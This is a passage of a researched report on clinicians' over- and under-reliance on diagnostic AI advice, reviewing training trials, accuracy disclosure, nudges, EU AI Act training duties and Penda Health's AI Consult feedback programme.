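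Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

These averages understate the effect of the faulty recommendations, because only three of the six recommendations in the second group contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses corresponds to a gap of about 29 points on the cases with errors.

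Automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training had any effect. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many. There was also no group working without AI, so we don't know whether the physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. Because nobody recorded an answer before seeing the advice, we can't calculate a wrong switch rate.

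The same research group had earlier tested whether physicians trained in AI benefit from a language model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians took AI training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources with or without a language model. LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, reports average scores of 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without it among 58 physicians.

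That is a gain of 28 points, compared with the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found among US physicians who had not taken such a course. The training might explain the difference. Drawing on the literature, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) suggests that larger gains may depend on AI-literacy training or on structured ways of working with the AI.

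The scores give little support for this. Physicians with the language model did about equally well in the two trials, with a mean of 71% in Pakistan and a median of 76% in the United States. Physicians without it scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States, so the AI had more room to improve scores in Pakistan. The trials also used different versions of GPT-4, and their scores may not be comparable. Even in two trials by the Pakistani group, trained physicians with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71% in one and 85% in the other.

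To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomize physicians to a course or no course and then give everyone the same AI. Such trials with qualified physicians are hard to find. The Pakistani group's 2026 trial tested a nudge that displayed an accuracy rating beside each recommendation, but it again enrolled only AI-trained physicians. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested general practitioners and internists before and after an intervention, so any improvement could come from practice with the test rather than from the course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built exercise.

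A brief form of AI literacy training is a warning that the AI makes mistakes, which has some experimental support outside clinical work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, about 200 people classified samples with help from a biased AI system, and some of them were warned about errors. Of those warned, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not reliably differ (24% with the warning and 21% without). The warning seems to have made people more alert without teaching them much about the error rate. Clinicians also need to know which cases the AI is likely to get wrong, and a general warning doesn't include that.

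### A randomized comparison with medical students

The closest study to the missing trial is an experiment on lung cancer at West China Hospital in Chengdu. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomized 336 second-year medical students both to a type of training and to taking the test afterwards with or without AI.

All the students heard a one-hour lecture on lung disease, then watched a 25-minute recorded workshop on diagnosing real patients. In one version, the lecturer worked through ten chest CT scans with the AI's annotations, which outlined each nodule (a small spot in the lung), listed its measurements and gave a probability of cancer. The other version had the same lecturer but no AI. Each student then judged whether the nodules on 30 other scans were cancerous, either with or without the AI's annotations.

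Half the 30 patients had cancer, which surgery and tissue analysis had confirmed. The rest had nodules that stayed unchanged over three years of follow-up. This is a firmer standard than the expert opinion that many reader studies use. The estimates from He and colleagues' regressions give these results for the four groups of 84 students:

| AI in training | AI in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
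|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 79% | 57% | 68% |
| No | Yes | 71% | 80% | 75% |
| Yes | No | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | 83% | 79% | 81% |

Students who had AI only in the test made far fewer false alarms than those who never had it, but they also missed more cancers. Training with AI eliminated this increase in missed cancers. Students who had AI in both training and the test caught 83% of cancers, compared with 71% for those who had it only in the test, with nearly the same specificity.

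He and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the AI's advice was right. Students who had trained with the AI agreed with its correct advice 85% of the time, compared with 77% for students who had not. They agreed with its wrong advice 34.5% of the time, compared with 33.3%, a difference well within chance. Few training experiments report both figures. On their face, these results fit calibrated reliance, since the trained students used correct advice more often without clearly accepting more wrong advice.

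The second result is weaker than the first. The agreement figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 30 scans (the paper gives its accuracy as 85%, which would mean 25.5 correct scans), so each group made about 420 decisions on wrong advice. If we treat those decisions as independent, the change in agreement with wrong advice could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 8. Agreement with wrong advice could therefore have risen as much as agreement with correct advice, which rose by 7 points.

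These figures also don't measure how often students switched to the AI's answer, because the students saw its output from the start. Some who agreed with wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. In simulated consultations run by Cusacovich and colleagues, the physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 39% of consultations even when the physician could not see it. The figure was 56% when the suggestion was visible, and the difference was not statistically significant.

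He and colleagues think the students came to understand the AI better. They argue that mere familiarity would have led students to accept more of its wrong advice too. But the workshop with AI also made students slightly better at diagnosis without it (71% against 68%). This extra skill would help them reject wrong advice, which could offset the effect of trusting the AI more and leave their agreement with wrong advice about the same.

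It isn't clear how much of this applies to qualified radiologists. The students had almost no experience of reading chest scans, so the ten annotated examples could have taught them about lung nodules as well as about the AI. An experienced radiologist already knows what a suspicious nodule looks like and would gain less from that part of the workshop. Even the best group of students, at 81%, still scored slightly below the AI alone.

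### Onboarding with sample output

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues provides the most data on radiologists who had been through onboarding. A separate analysis of 140 radiologists from that experiment examined which of them benefited from the AI. Before starting, all 140 were introduced to the system and shown examples of its predictions, which were meant to help them judge how much weight to give it.

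Averaged over 15 findings, the AI's effect still ranged from making one radiologist's probability estimates about 1.3 points less accurate to making another's 1.4 points more accurate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from 6 to 14 points, so the change was noticeable for those the AI helped or harmed most.

Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, and previous experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained. The last result is weak evidence against the idea that clinicians will learn calibration simply by using such tools, though the measure was crude because the survey asked only whether radiologists had such experience. Radiologists benefited more when the AI's prediction for a case was more accurate, and their onboarding had not equipped them to fully discount poor predictions.

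Because every radiologist received the onboarding, the analysis can't show whether it worked. They might have done worse without it, or just the same. The analysis shows only that a short introduction with sample predictions is not enough to make every radiologist benefit.

A department that picks its weakest readers for training and then tests them again will probably see an improvement even if the training was useless. A bad score is partly bad luck, and people who score badly once tend to score closer to their average the next time. In one study, the radiologists with the largest errors seemed to gain most from AI, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers measured initial errors on one set of cases and the gain on another.

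*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compared two introductions to an AI system for lung nodules, one designed to inform radiologists and the other to make them reflect. Twenty radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals each assessed seven CT scans, first without the AI's recommendation and then with it. Switch rates, meaning how often radiologists changed their answer after seeing the recommendation, could be calculated from these data, but each radiologist received only one of the introductions, and the 140 assessments would include very few cases of wrong advice.

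The choice of samples probably matters more than their number. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a hospital shows its staff ten randomly chosen outputs. On average one will be wrong, and there is a 35% chance that none will be. Even clinicians who saw one error would not know what kind of case to watch for.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose better examples. They assume that a person starts with a rule of thumb for when to follow the AI, and that after seeing an example where the rule gives the wrong result, the person will apply the lesson to similar cases. An algorithm can then look for the small set of examples that would correct the most mistakes across all cases.

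Trainees answer each selected question with the AI's help, learn the right answer and write a rule about when to rely on the AI. Researchers tested this with crowd workers who answered questions about written passages. The training improved performance among workers who drew the right lesson from the examples, but some workers didn't draw that lesson.

Mozannar and other colleagues tried to fix this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). An algorithm finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model then describes each group in words, so that trainees get the rule as well as the examples. In breast screening, a hypothetical rule is that the software often misses cancers in very dense tissue, so a low score there deserves little weight. The researchers tested the method on recognizing objects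 in images and answering questions, again with non-clinicians.

For diagnostic AI, the method would need many local cases with known diagnoses and a record of how clinicians responded to the AI's advice. Most hospitals don't keep such records. Pesapane's proposal that radiologists write one line about every disagreement with the AI would supply some of them. The rules would also need checking after each software update.

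### Practice on cases where the AI fails

The idea of training people on machine failures comes from research on industrial automation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people operate a simulated technical process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, the aid gave wrong diagnoses to only some of the participants.

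The researchers recorded how much of the relevant system information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but still less than they should have. When the aid later gave a false recommendation, those who followed it tended to have checked the least.

The training thus increased checking, which should lead to fewer wrong switches, but the experiment was too small to establish how much it reduced them. Checking may also help a radiologist less than it helps an operator, who can look up a pressure reading that shows whether a valve has failed. A radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow may be no surer than before, because the evidence is ambiguous.

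Medical researchers have often used deliberately wrong advice to measure over-reliance, but hardly ever to teach clinicians how to avoid it. Some experiments have even started by showing clinicians only correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read ten cases with correct suggestions before seeing any wrong ones. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. No group saw errors in the first ten cases, so nobody knows how much starting with only correct suggestions contributed to the drop.

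Recommendations for training clinicians to work with diagnostic AI go beyond the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in the care of severe infections, advises hospitals to train staff in simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. It also suggests pausing to think whenever the AI conflicts with bedside findings. Both ideas are sensible, but the review does not test them.

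The main danger is that clinicians learn to distrust the system in general. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right in 78% of the disagreements in which exactly one party was right. With that share, the formula for the net change in accuracy implies that the wrong switch rate must fall by about 3.5 points (0.78 divided by 0.22) to offset each point that training takes off the correct switch rate. If failure practice lowered the correct rate from 64% to 59%, the wrong rate would have to fall from 35% to below 17% before accuracy improved.

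If the AI's advice is wrong in half the training cases, trainees may conclude that it is wrong half the time in practice and reject correct advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees how common errors are in practice and by including cases where the AI catches something that clinicians usually miss. Grouping the failures by type would also help trainees learn which kinds of cases to be suspicious of, so that they can keep using correct advice elsewhere.

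### Learning to judge one's own ability

When a clinician and the AI disagree, the right response depends on how accurate each of them is, so clinicians who overestimate their own accuracy will reject too much good advice. Training can address this without teaching anything about the AI.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested this idea by asking 249 people to solve logical reasoning problems with AI advice. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. Some participants took a tutorial that pointed out their own mistakes and showed them that the AI could be wrong too.

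The tutorial helped people estimate their own performance more accurately, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. It may have made reliance worse for those who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because they learned they were better than they had thought and began to overrule an AI that was still more accurate than they were.

Jackson and colleagues found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. A course that only lowers clinicians' self-confidence could therefore make them switch to the AI's answer more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, which might benefit a trainee and harm a specialist.

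In radiology, Martin found that well-judged confidence correlated with gains from AI, which gives the tutorial some indirect support. The tutorial has been tested only in the laboratory, on logic puzzles, so its effect on clinicians is unknown.

A clinical version of the tutorial would need cases with firm diagnoses, such as the surgically confirmed cancers in the Chengdu experiment. It would also have to report results by type of case, because a radiologist can be excellent at finding fractures and mediocre at judging lung nodules, and a single score would be misleading for both. The puzzle experiment suggests giving the tutorial only to people who overrate themselves, so a department would have to measure self-assessment before assigning anyone to it.

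### What EU law asks of hospitals

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses staff training in three places. Article 4 required organizations that supply or use AI to do what they could to give their staff enough AI literacy for their roles. The requirement took effect in February 2025 and covered all AI systems, including general chatbots that hospitals provide to their physicians.

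Two further articles concern high-risk systems, which under the 2024 text include most diagnostic software regulated as a medical device. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires suppliers to build the systems so that those people can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

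Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable in July 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. The legislative proposal assigned the later date to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. It would also have replaced the direct duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments and the European Commission to encourage AI literacy. Hospitals therefore need to check the amended text of that article rather than rely on the 2024 wording.

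The 2024 Act did not require a set number of hours, a particular syllabus or a test of whether staff can recognize wrong advice. Under Articles 14 and 26, a hospital could train staff with either a general lecture on automation bias or exercises based on its own software's failures. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

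## Telling clinicians how accurate the AI has been

A hospital can also tell its clinicians how accurate an AI system has been, which could help both those who trust it too little and those who trust it too much. If the system is right 90% of the time, a radiologist who thought it was right 60% of the time has a reason to accept more of its advice, and one who thought it was nearly perfect has a reason to check more of it.

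Physicians seem to want to know how accurate an AI has been. Those interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted to assess AI by its accuracy, error rates and false positives, and expected proper validation before routine use. They also worried that the training data might not represent their patients. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Without such a warning, past errors are one of the few clues to when it might be wrong.

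### What a track record can include

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Share of all the AI's answers that were right |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease whom the AI flagged |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whom the AI cleared |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong |
| False omission rate | Share of all-clears that were wrong |

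A hospital can give any of these figures for all patients together or for each patient group. Separate figures can matter a lot when accuracy differs between groups. Suppose software catches 95% of cancers in women with less dense breasts and 70% in women with very dense breasts, and a fifth of the cancers are in the second group. A clinician who saw only the overall sensitivity, 90%, could greatly overestimate the software's sensitivity in very dense breasts.

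A vendor's accuracy figures may also not hold for another hospital's patients or scanners. This is a reason for local validation, which means testing the software on the hospital's own past cases. Validation is slow for rare diseases because it takes many scans to find enough cases. If 1% of women have breast cancer, 1,000 screening mammograms will contain about ten cancers. If the software catches seven of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 35% to 93%. Measuring sensitivity to within 10 points either way takes about 80 cancers, or 8,000 mammograms.

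A hospital can measure the AI's accuracy sooner by collecting known cancers from past years. But the share of the AI's flags that are wrong will be much lower in this collection than in daily screening, because cancer is much more common in the collection.

### The same software at 1% and 20% prevalence

Suppose an AI system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. One clinic uses it for screening, where 1% of patients have the disease, and another uses it for patients with symptoms, of whom 20% have it. For every 1,000 patients, the two clinics would see these results:

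| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 9 | 180 |
| False flags | 99 | 80 |
| **Share of flags that are wrong** | **92%** | **31%** |
| Correct all-clears | 891 | 720 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 20 |
| **Share of all-clears that are wrong** | **0.1%** | **2.7%** |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In the screening clinic, the AI wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients (10%) and correctly flags nine patients with the disease. In both clinics, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 9, because the AI flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The odds start at 1 to 99 in the screening clinic and 1 to 4 in the other, so a flagged patient has an 8% chance of disease in the first and a 69% chance in the second.

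Overall accuracy is 90% in both clinics. Clinicians who knew only that number might expect one flag in ten to be wrong, but the real share is about nine in ten at the screening clinic and three in ten at the other. Useless software can also have high accuracy. A program that cleared every patient at the screening clinic would be 99% accurate but would never find the disease.

Published mammography results show the same effect. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' set, where half the women had cancer, 95% of the software's flags were right. If 1% had cancer, about 15% of flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots false discovery rates for invasive breast cancer on an axis from 60% to 100% and false omission rates on one from 0% to 0.7%.

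A more basic limitation of a single accuracy figure is that it is the same for every patient. It can help a clinician decide how much to trust the AI in general, but not which advice to reject. Separate error rates for flags and all-clears are more useful because they at least differ between two kinds of advice, but clinicians still have to interpret them carefully. In the screening clinic, 92% of flags are wrong, yet a clinician who dismissed them all would miss nine of every ten patients with the disease.

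Telling jurors an AI's error rate can also affect a clinician's legal position. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but only a third did so after learning the AI's false omission rate. That rate was 1%, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The experiment tested jurors, who judge a decision afterwards, and clinicians may use such figures differently.

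### A benchmark figure with a traffic light

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Pakistani group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a nudge, a small change in how a screen presents information, that included the AI's track record. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes (written patient cases), each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that they could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

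Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. Those in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which was the same for every vignette, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light color.

According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's color depended on the average confidence rating that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

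The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the two cues together helped physicians when half the advice was wrong.

This study is weak evidence for telling clinicians how accurate the AI has been, because the researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The benchmark figure was probably less useful. It appeared beside both correct and flawed recommendations, so only the traffic light could help physicians identify the flawed ones. A trial with two more groups, one shown only the benchmark figure and the other only the traffic light, could separate their effects.

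The traffic light may also work less well in a clinic. People inserted the errors in this trial, and a language model may detect those more easily than its own errors. The rule for red could also cause problems, because if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, a recommendation that the models rated 85% likely to be correct would get a red light even though it was very probably right.

The published abstract gives one score for all six vignettes and no separate result for the three with correct advice, so we can't tell whether the nudge made physicians reject good recommendations. The average gain of 7.6 points could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the flawed vignettes and no change on the others, or a gain of about 20 on the flawed vignettes and a loss of about 5 on the others.

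Under either possibility, the net benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points and the second would lower it by about 2.5. The registry entry includes a plan to compare the nudge's effect across the colors, which would help show which pattern is right if green lights mostly accompanied correct advice.

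### Trust calibration without a track record

The physicians in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) never learned how accurate the AI was, although the title suggests a test of disclosure. The study, at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan, gave 20 physicians 20 written cases based on real patients. The medical histories came from AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room and lists ten possible diagnoses. Physicians had three minutes per case to name one to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list included the correct diagnosis in ten cases.

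Half the physicians also received what the researchers called trust calibration. It consisted of one sentence asking them to consider whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether they believed it was. The control group saw the same cases and lists without the sentence or the question.

Physicians who answered the question diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

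Physicians were poor at judging whether a list contained the correct diagnosis. They answered yes for 87 of the 100 lists that did, but also for 64 of the 100 that did not. Overall, they believed the correct diagnosis was listed about three-quarters of the time, when it was listed half the time.

At the end, both groups estimated the list's accuracy. The typical estimate was 72.5% among physicians who had answered the question and 45% in the control group. The list had contained the final diagnosis in 45% of the 381 hospital cases from which the researchers chose their 20. The control group's typical estimate was thus almost exactly right, while Sakamoto and colleagues put the other group's overestimate at about 30 percentage points. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but asking physicians to think about the AI's reliability clearly did not give them an accurate idea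 of it.

Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they judged correctly whether the AI's list included the right diagnosis, and 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues infer from this that better calibration might improve diagnosis. But working out the diagnosis could easily be what made physicians' judgments of the list correct, because they then only needed to look for that diagnosis on it. In their next trial, the researchers plan to tell physicians the AI's accuracy and alert those who trust it too much or too little. They estimate needing about 158 participants.

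### Information about the model after its advice

In Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, physicians did learn about a model's quality, but only after they had seen its predictions. Thirty-two physicians, nearly all still in training, chose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They made each choice at least three times as new information appeared:

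1. Results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favored the first treatment.
2. A simulated AI model's predictions of survival and side effects for this patient.
3. The model's performance in external validation, and whether its training data included similar patients.

Most of the switching happened at the second step, before physicians knew anything about the model's quality. In one scenario, the model predicted no survival benefit from the first treatment, and 21 of the 32 physicians switched to the second treatment. In another, the model also predicted worse side effects from the first treatment, and 28 switched.

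In the third step, physicians' confidence in their choice and their ratings of the model's reliability generally rose when they learned that it had trained on similar patients and fell when they learned that it had not. Their choices changed less consistently. In one scenario, only three of the 23 physicians who had switched on the model's advice switched again after learning that its training data included nobody like the patient. In another scenario, nine physicians switched again.

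Interviews with six of the physicians suggest why the warning had so little effect in the first scenario. One treated it as "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". Another felt more confident "because it's being honest about it". Good validation results seem to have reassured physicians even about a patient to whom those results might not apply.

We can't say how many of these choices were mistakes, because the patients were invented and the choice between treatments had no correct answer. The clinical trial had excluded patients like the one in the first scenario, so following the model wasn't obviously worse than following the trial. The study also had no comparison group that made the same choices without the quality information.

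The order of the steps may have mattered, since physicians committed to a treatment before they read about the model's limits. Hussain and colleagues suggest that software could require clinicians to review a model's quality before they see its predictions. Clinicians might still misunderstand what they review. In three scenarios, physicians also saw whether the model could reproduce the clinical trial's results in a separate group of patients. Twenty of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this test afterwards, although their confidence had risen or fallen with its result.

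Giving clinicians more information may not even change their attitudes. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians about a fictional tool called MedAssist. It used a SMART (sequential multiple-assignment randomized trial) vignette design, in which physicians read a story in stages, with the version of each stage chosen at random. The patient in the story needed a decision about either an antidepressant or a referral for an attention-deficit assessment. One stage gave either more or less information about the tool.

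The amount of information had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their decision or on how much they thought MedAssist improved care. Exploratory analyses also showed no effect on their willingness to use the tool. Kim and colleagues suggest that physicians who are already overloaded with alerts and records may not respond to extra detail.

All these outcomes were self-reported, and the study did not score the tool's recommendation as right or wrong, so it provides little evidence about calibrated reliance. Physicians could have become better at rejecting bad advice without rating the tool any differently.

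### Justified uptake or uncritical acceptance

Supporters of disclosure expect clinicians to reject less of an AI's correct advice once they know how accurate it is. Critics expect clinicians to use a high accuracy figure as an excuse to stop checking the advice. The same figure could have both effects, because a general increase in trust would raise both the correct switch rate and the wrong switch rate.

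The first expectation has some support outside medicine. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased people's reliance on it, though that doesn't show that the extra reliance was justified.

People can also underuse an AI after learning that it has been accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on a task where they scored 37% alone. Seeing its answers raised their score to only 49.8%. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as in the past, accepting every answer would have raised their score by three times as much. The experiment was small (its test statistics imply 27 participants), and everyone was told the 76% figure, so participants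 might have used the AI even less without that information. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight after studying its measured performance.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues offers indirect evidence for the second expectation, because its radiologists at first saw only correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists then rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. The experiment had no comparison group, so the initial run of correct suggestions may have had little to do with that drop.

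A warning beside the accuracy figure might limit uncritical acceptance, but it would have to be forceful, and a standard line saying that the AI can make mistakes may do very little. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested statements about software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. In the first experiment, telling participants about the software's benefits or drawbacks made no difference. In the second, a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance, and a third experiment found a similar result when fewer of the images showed cancer.

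Showing people the AI's record next to their own might help them judge which to believe. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tried this with members of the public who chose meals for managing diabetes. All 108 participants answered 20 questions alone and then with the AI's suggestion. They corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers after a right suggestion (42%), but gave up 94 of 203 right answers after a wrong one (46%), so they were no better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

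Eighteen of them then saw a chart of the AI's past performance and their own before answering each question a final time. The abstract lists the chart among the displays that significantly improved accuracy, but the results section gives a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants also became slightly worse at following the AI selectively, but not significantly so. Because the chart showed both the AI's performance and the participants' own, even a clear result would not have shown which of the two mattered.

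None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see an AI's real track record and then reported both switch rates. The existing results suggest that a generic figure such as "90% accurate" would be a poor choice for such a trial. The trial would have a better chance of success if it showed clinicians how often the AI's flags and all-clears are wrong at their own clinic's prevalence, with separate results for the patients in whom the AI does worst. A radiologist with those figures could accept most all-clears but check dense breasts more carefully, because the software tends to miss cancers in them.

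## Feedback on results and on clinicians' own use of the AI

Performance feedback, either outcome or behavioral, covers a clinician's own decisions, whereas a published accuracy figure describes cases she mostly never saw. With outcome feedback, a radiologist who disagreed with the AI later learns which of them was right. Behavioral feedback describes how she uses the AI, for example that she rejects 30% of its positive findings while her colleagues reject 12%.

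Only outcome feedback shows which advice was good. A radiologist who learns that the software is usually wrong about one kind of shadow and usually right about another can reject more of the first and accept more of the second, which would improve both switch rates. If she gets only behavioral feedback, such as that she rejects more findings than her colleagues, she may start accepting more correct and incorrect findings alike. But a hospital can calculate behavioral feedback the same day from its own records, without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

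### Why clinicians rarely learn who was right

Some diagnoses take years to confirm. In the Chengdu lung cancer experiment, the researchers counted a nodule as harmless only after three years without change. A clinician's own decision also affects whether she learns if she was right, because patients with a suspected disease have more tests, while patients she has cleared usually go home.

| Disagreement | Clinician's decision | Usual next step | Error that stays hidden |
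|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags disease, clinician doubts it | Accepts the flag | More tests | None |
| AI flags disease, clinician doubts it | Rejects the flag | No tests | Rejecting a correct flag |
| AI finds nothing, clinician suspects disease | Accepts the all-clear | No tests | Accepting a wrong all-clear |
| AI finds nothing, clinician suspects disease | Rejects the all-clear | More tests | None |

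Both hidden errors leave a patient with an undiagnosed disease, one through under-reliance on the AI and the other through over-reliance. The mistakes clinicians hear about are mostly false alarms, so ordinary feedback may lead them to clear more patients, although a missed disease is usually the worse error.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. An AI alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri learned that the AI was right because she had followed its advice. If she had ignored it, the boy would have gone home, and she might never have learned of the defect.

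In the hospital system that introduced software for lung clots, few patients had a second scan that could help show whether the first reading was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham followed 35,896 patients after a first scan with AI, and 96.2% had no second scan within 30 days. Those who did included some patients whose radiologist had rejected a clot flagged by the software on the first scan. On the second scan, the software and the radiologist agreed that there was no clot in 65% of these patients and that there was one in 31%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 26 patients, or about one in twenty of those whose flags radiologists had rejected.

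Those 26 are also unlikely to be typical. Physicians tend to order a second scan when a patient gets worse or the first result was in doubt, so clots are probably more common in this group than among patients who never came back. Some of the clots may also have formed after the first scan. If the hospital used these results as feedback, it would be telling its radiologists that about a third of their rejections were mistakes, when the true share could be much lower.

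### AI Consult at Penda Health

The alert on Njeri's screen came from AI Consult, a tool that the clinic network Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and one year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda used behavioral feedback to get these clinicians to act on the tool's advice.

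In an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they used it in 4% of visits at first and in 47% eight months later, after an organized campaign to promote it. The evaluation also warns that overconfidence makes this kind of tool less useful, because clinicians who feel sure of themselves don't ask for advice. Penda audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but in many of them clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice.

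The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 automatically checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means it found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert signals a serious concern in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge (itself a protocol), but the clinician can then leave the notes unchanged.

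From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown, but displayed nothing. The researchers could therefore count alerts in both groups. There were 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, and they saw patients in 39,849 visits. (The group sizes in the paper's own table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits for the AI group where the table has 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

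Penda judged clinicians' use of the tool by one number, the "left in red" rate. This is the share of visits in which the software's last response was still red for at least one part of the notes. If a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the software checks again and the alert usually turns yellow or green. A visit can stay red because the clinician never saw the alert, didn't read it, or read it and disagreed.

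The left-in-red rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference at first. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good and decided to promote the tool more actively. From March 1, they sent each clinician in the AI group their own rate and their decile among their peers. Many were surprised by their position. A strong clinician at each clinic coached colleagues as a "champion", and managers publicly credited the people and clinics that used the tool well. Training sessions covered real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care.

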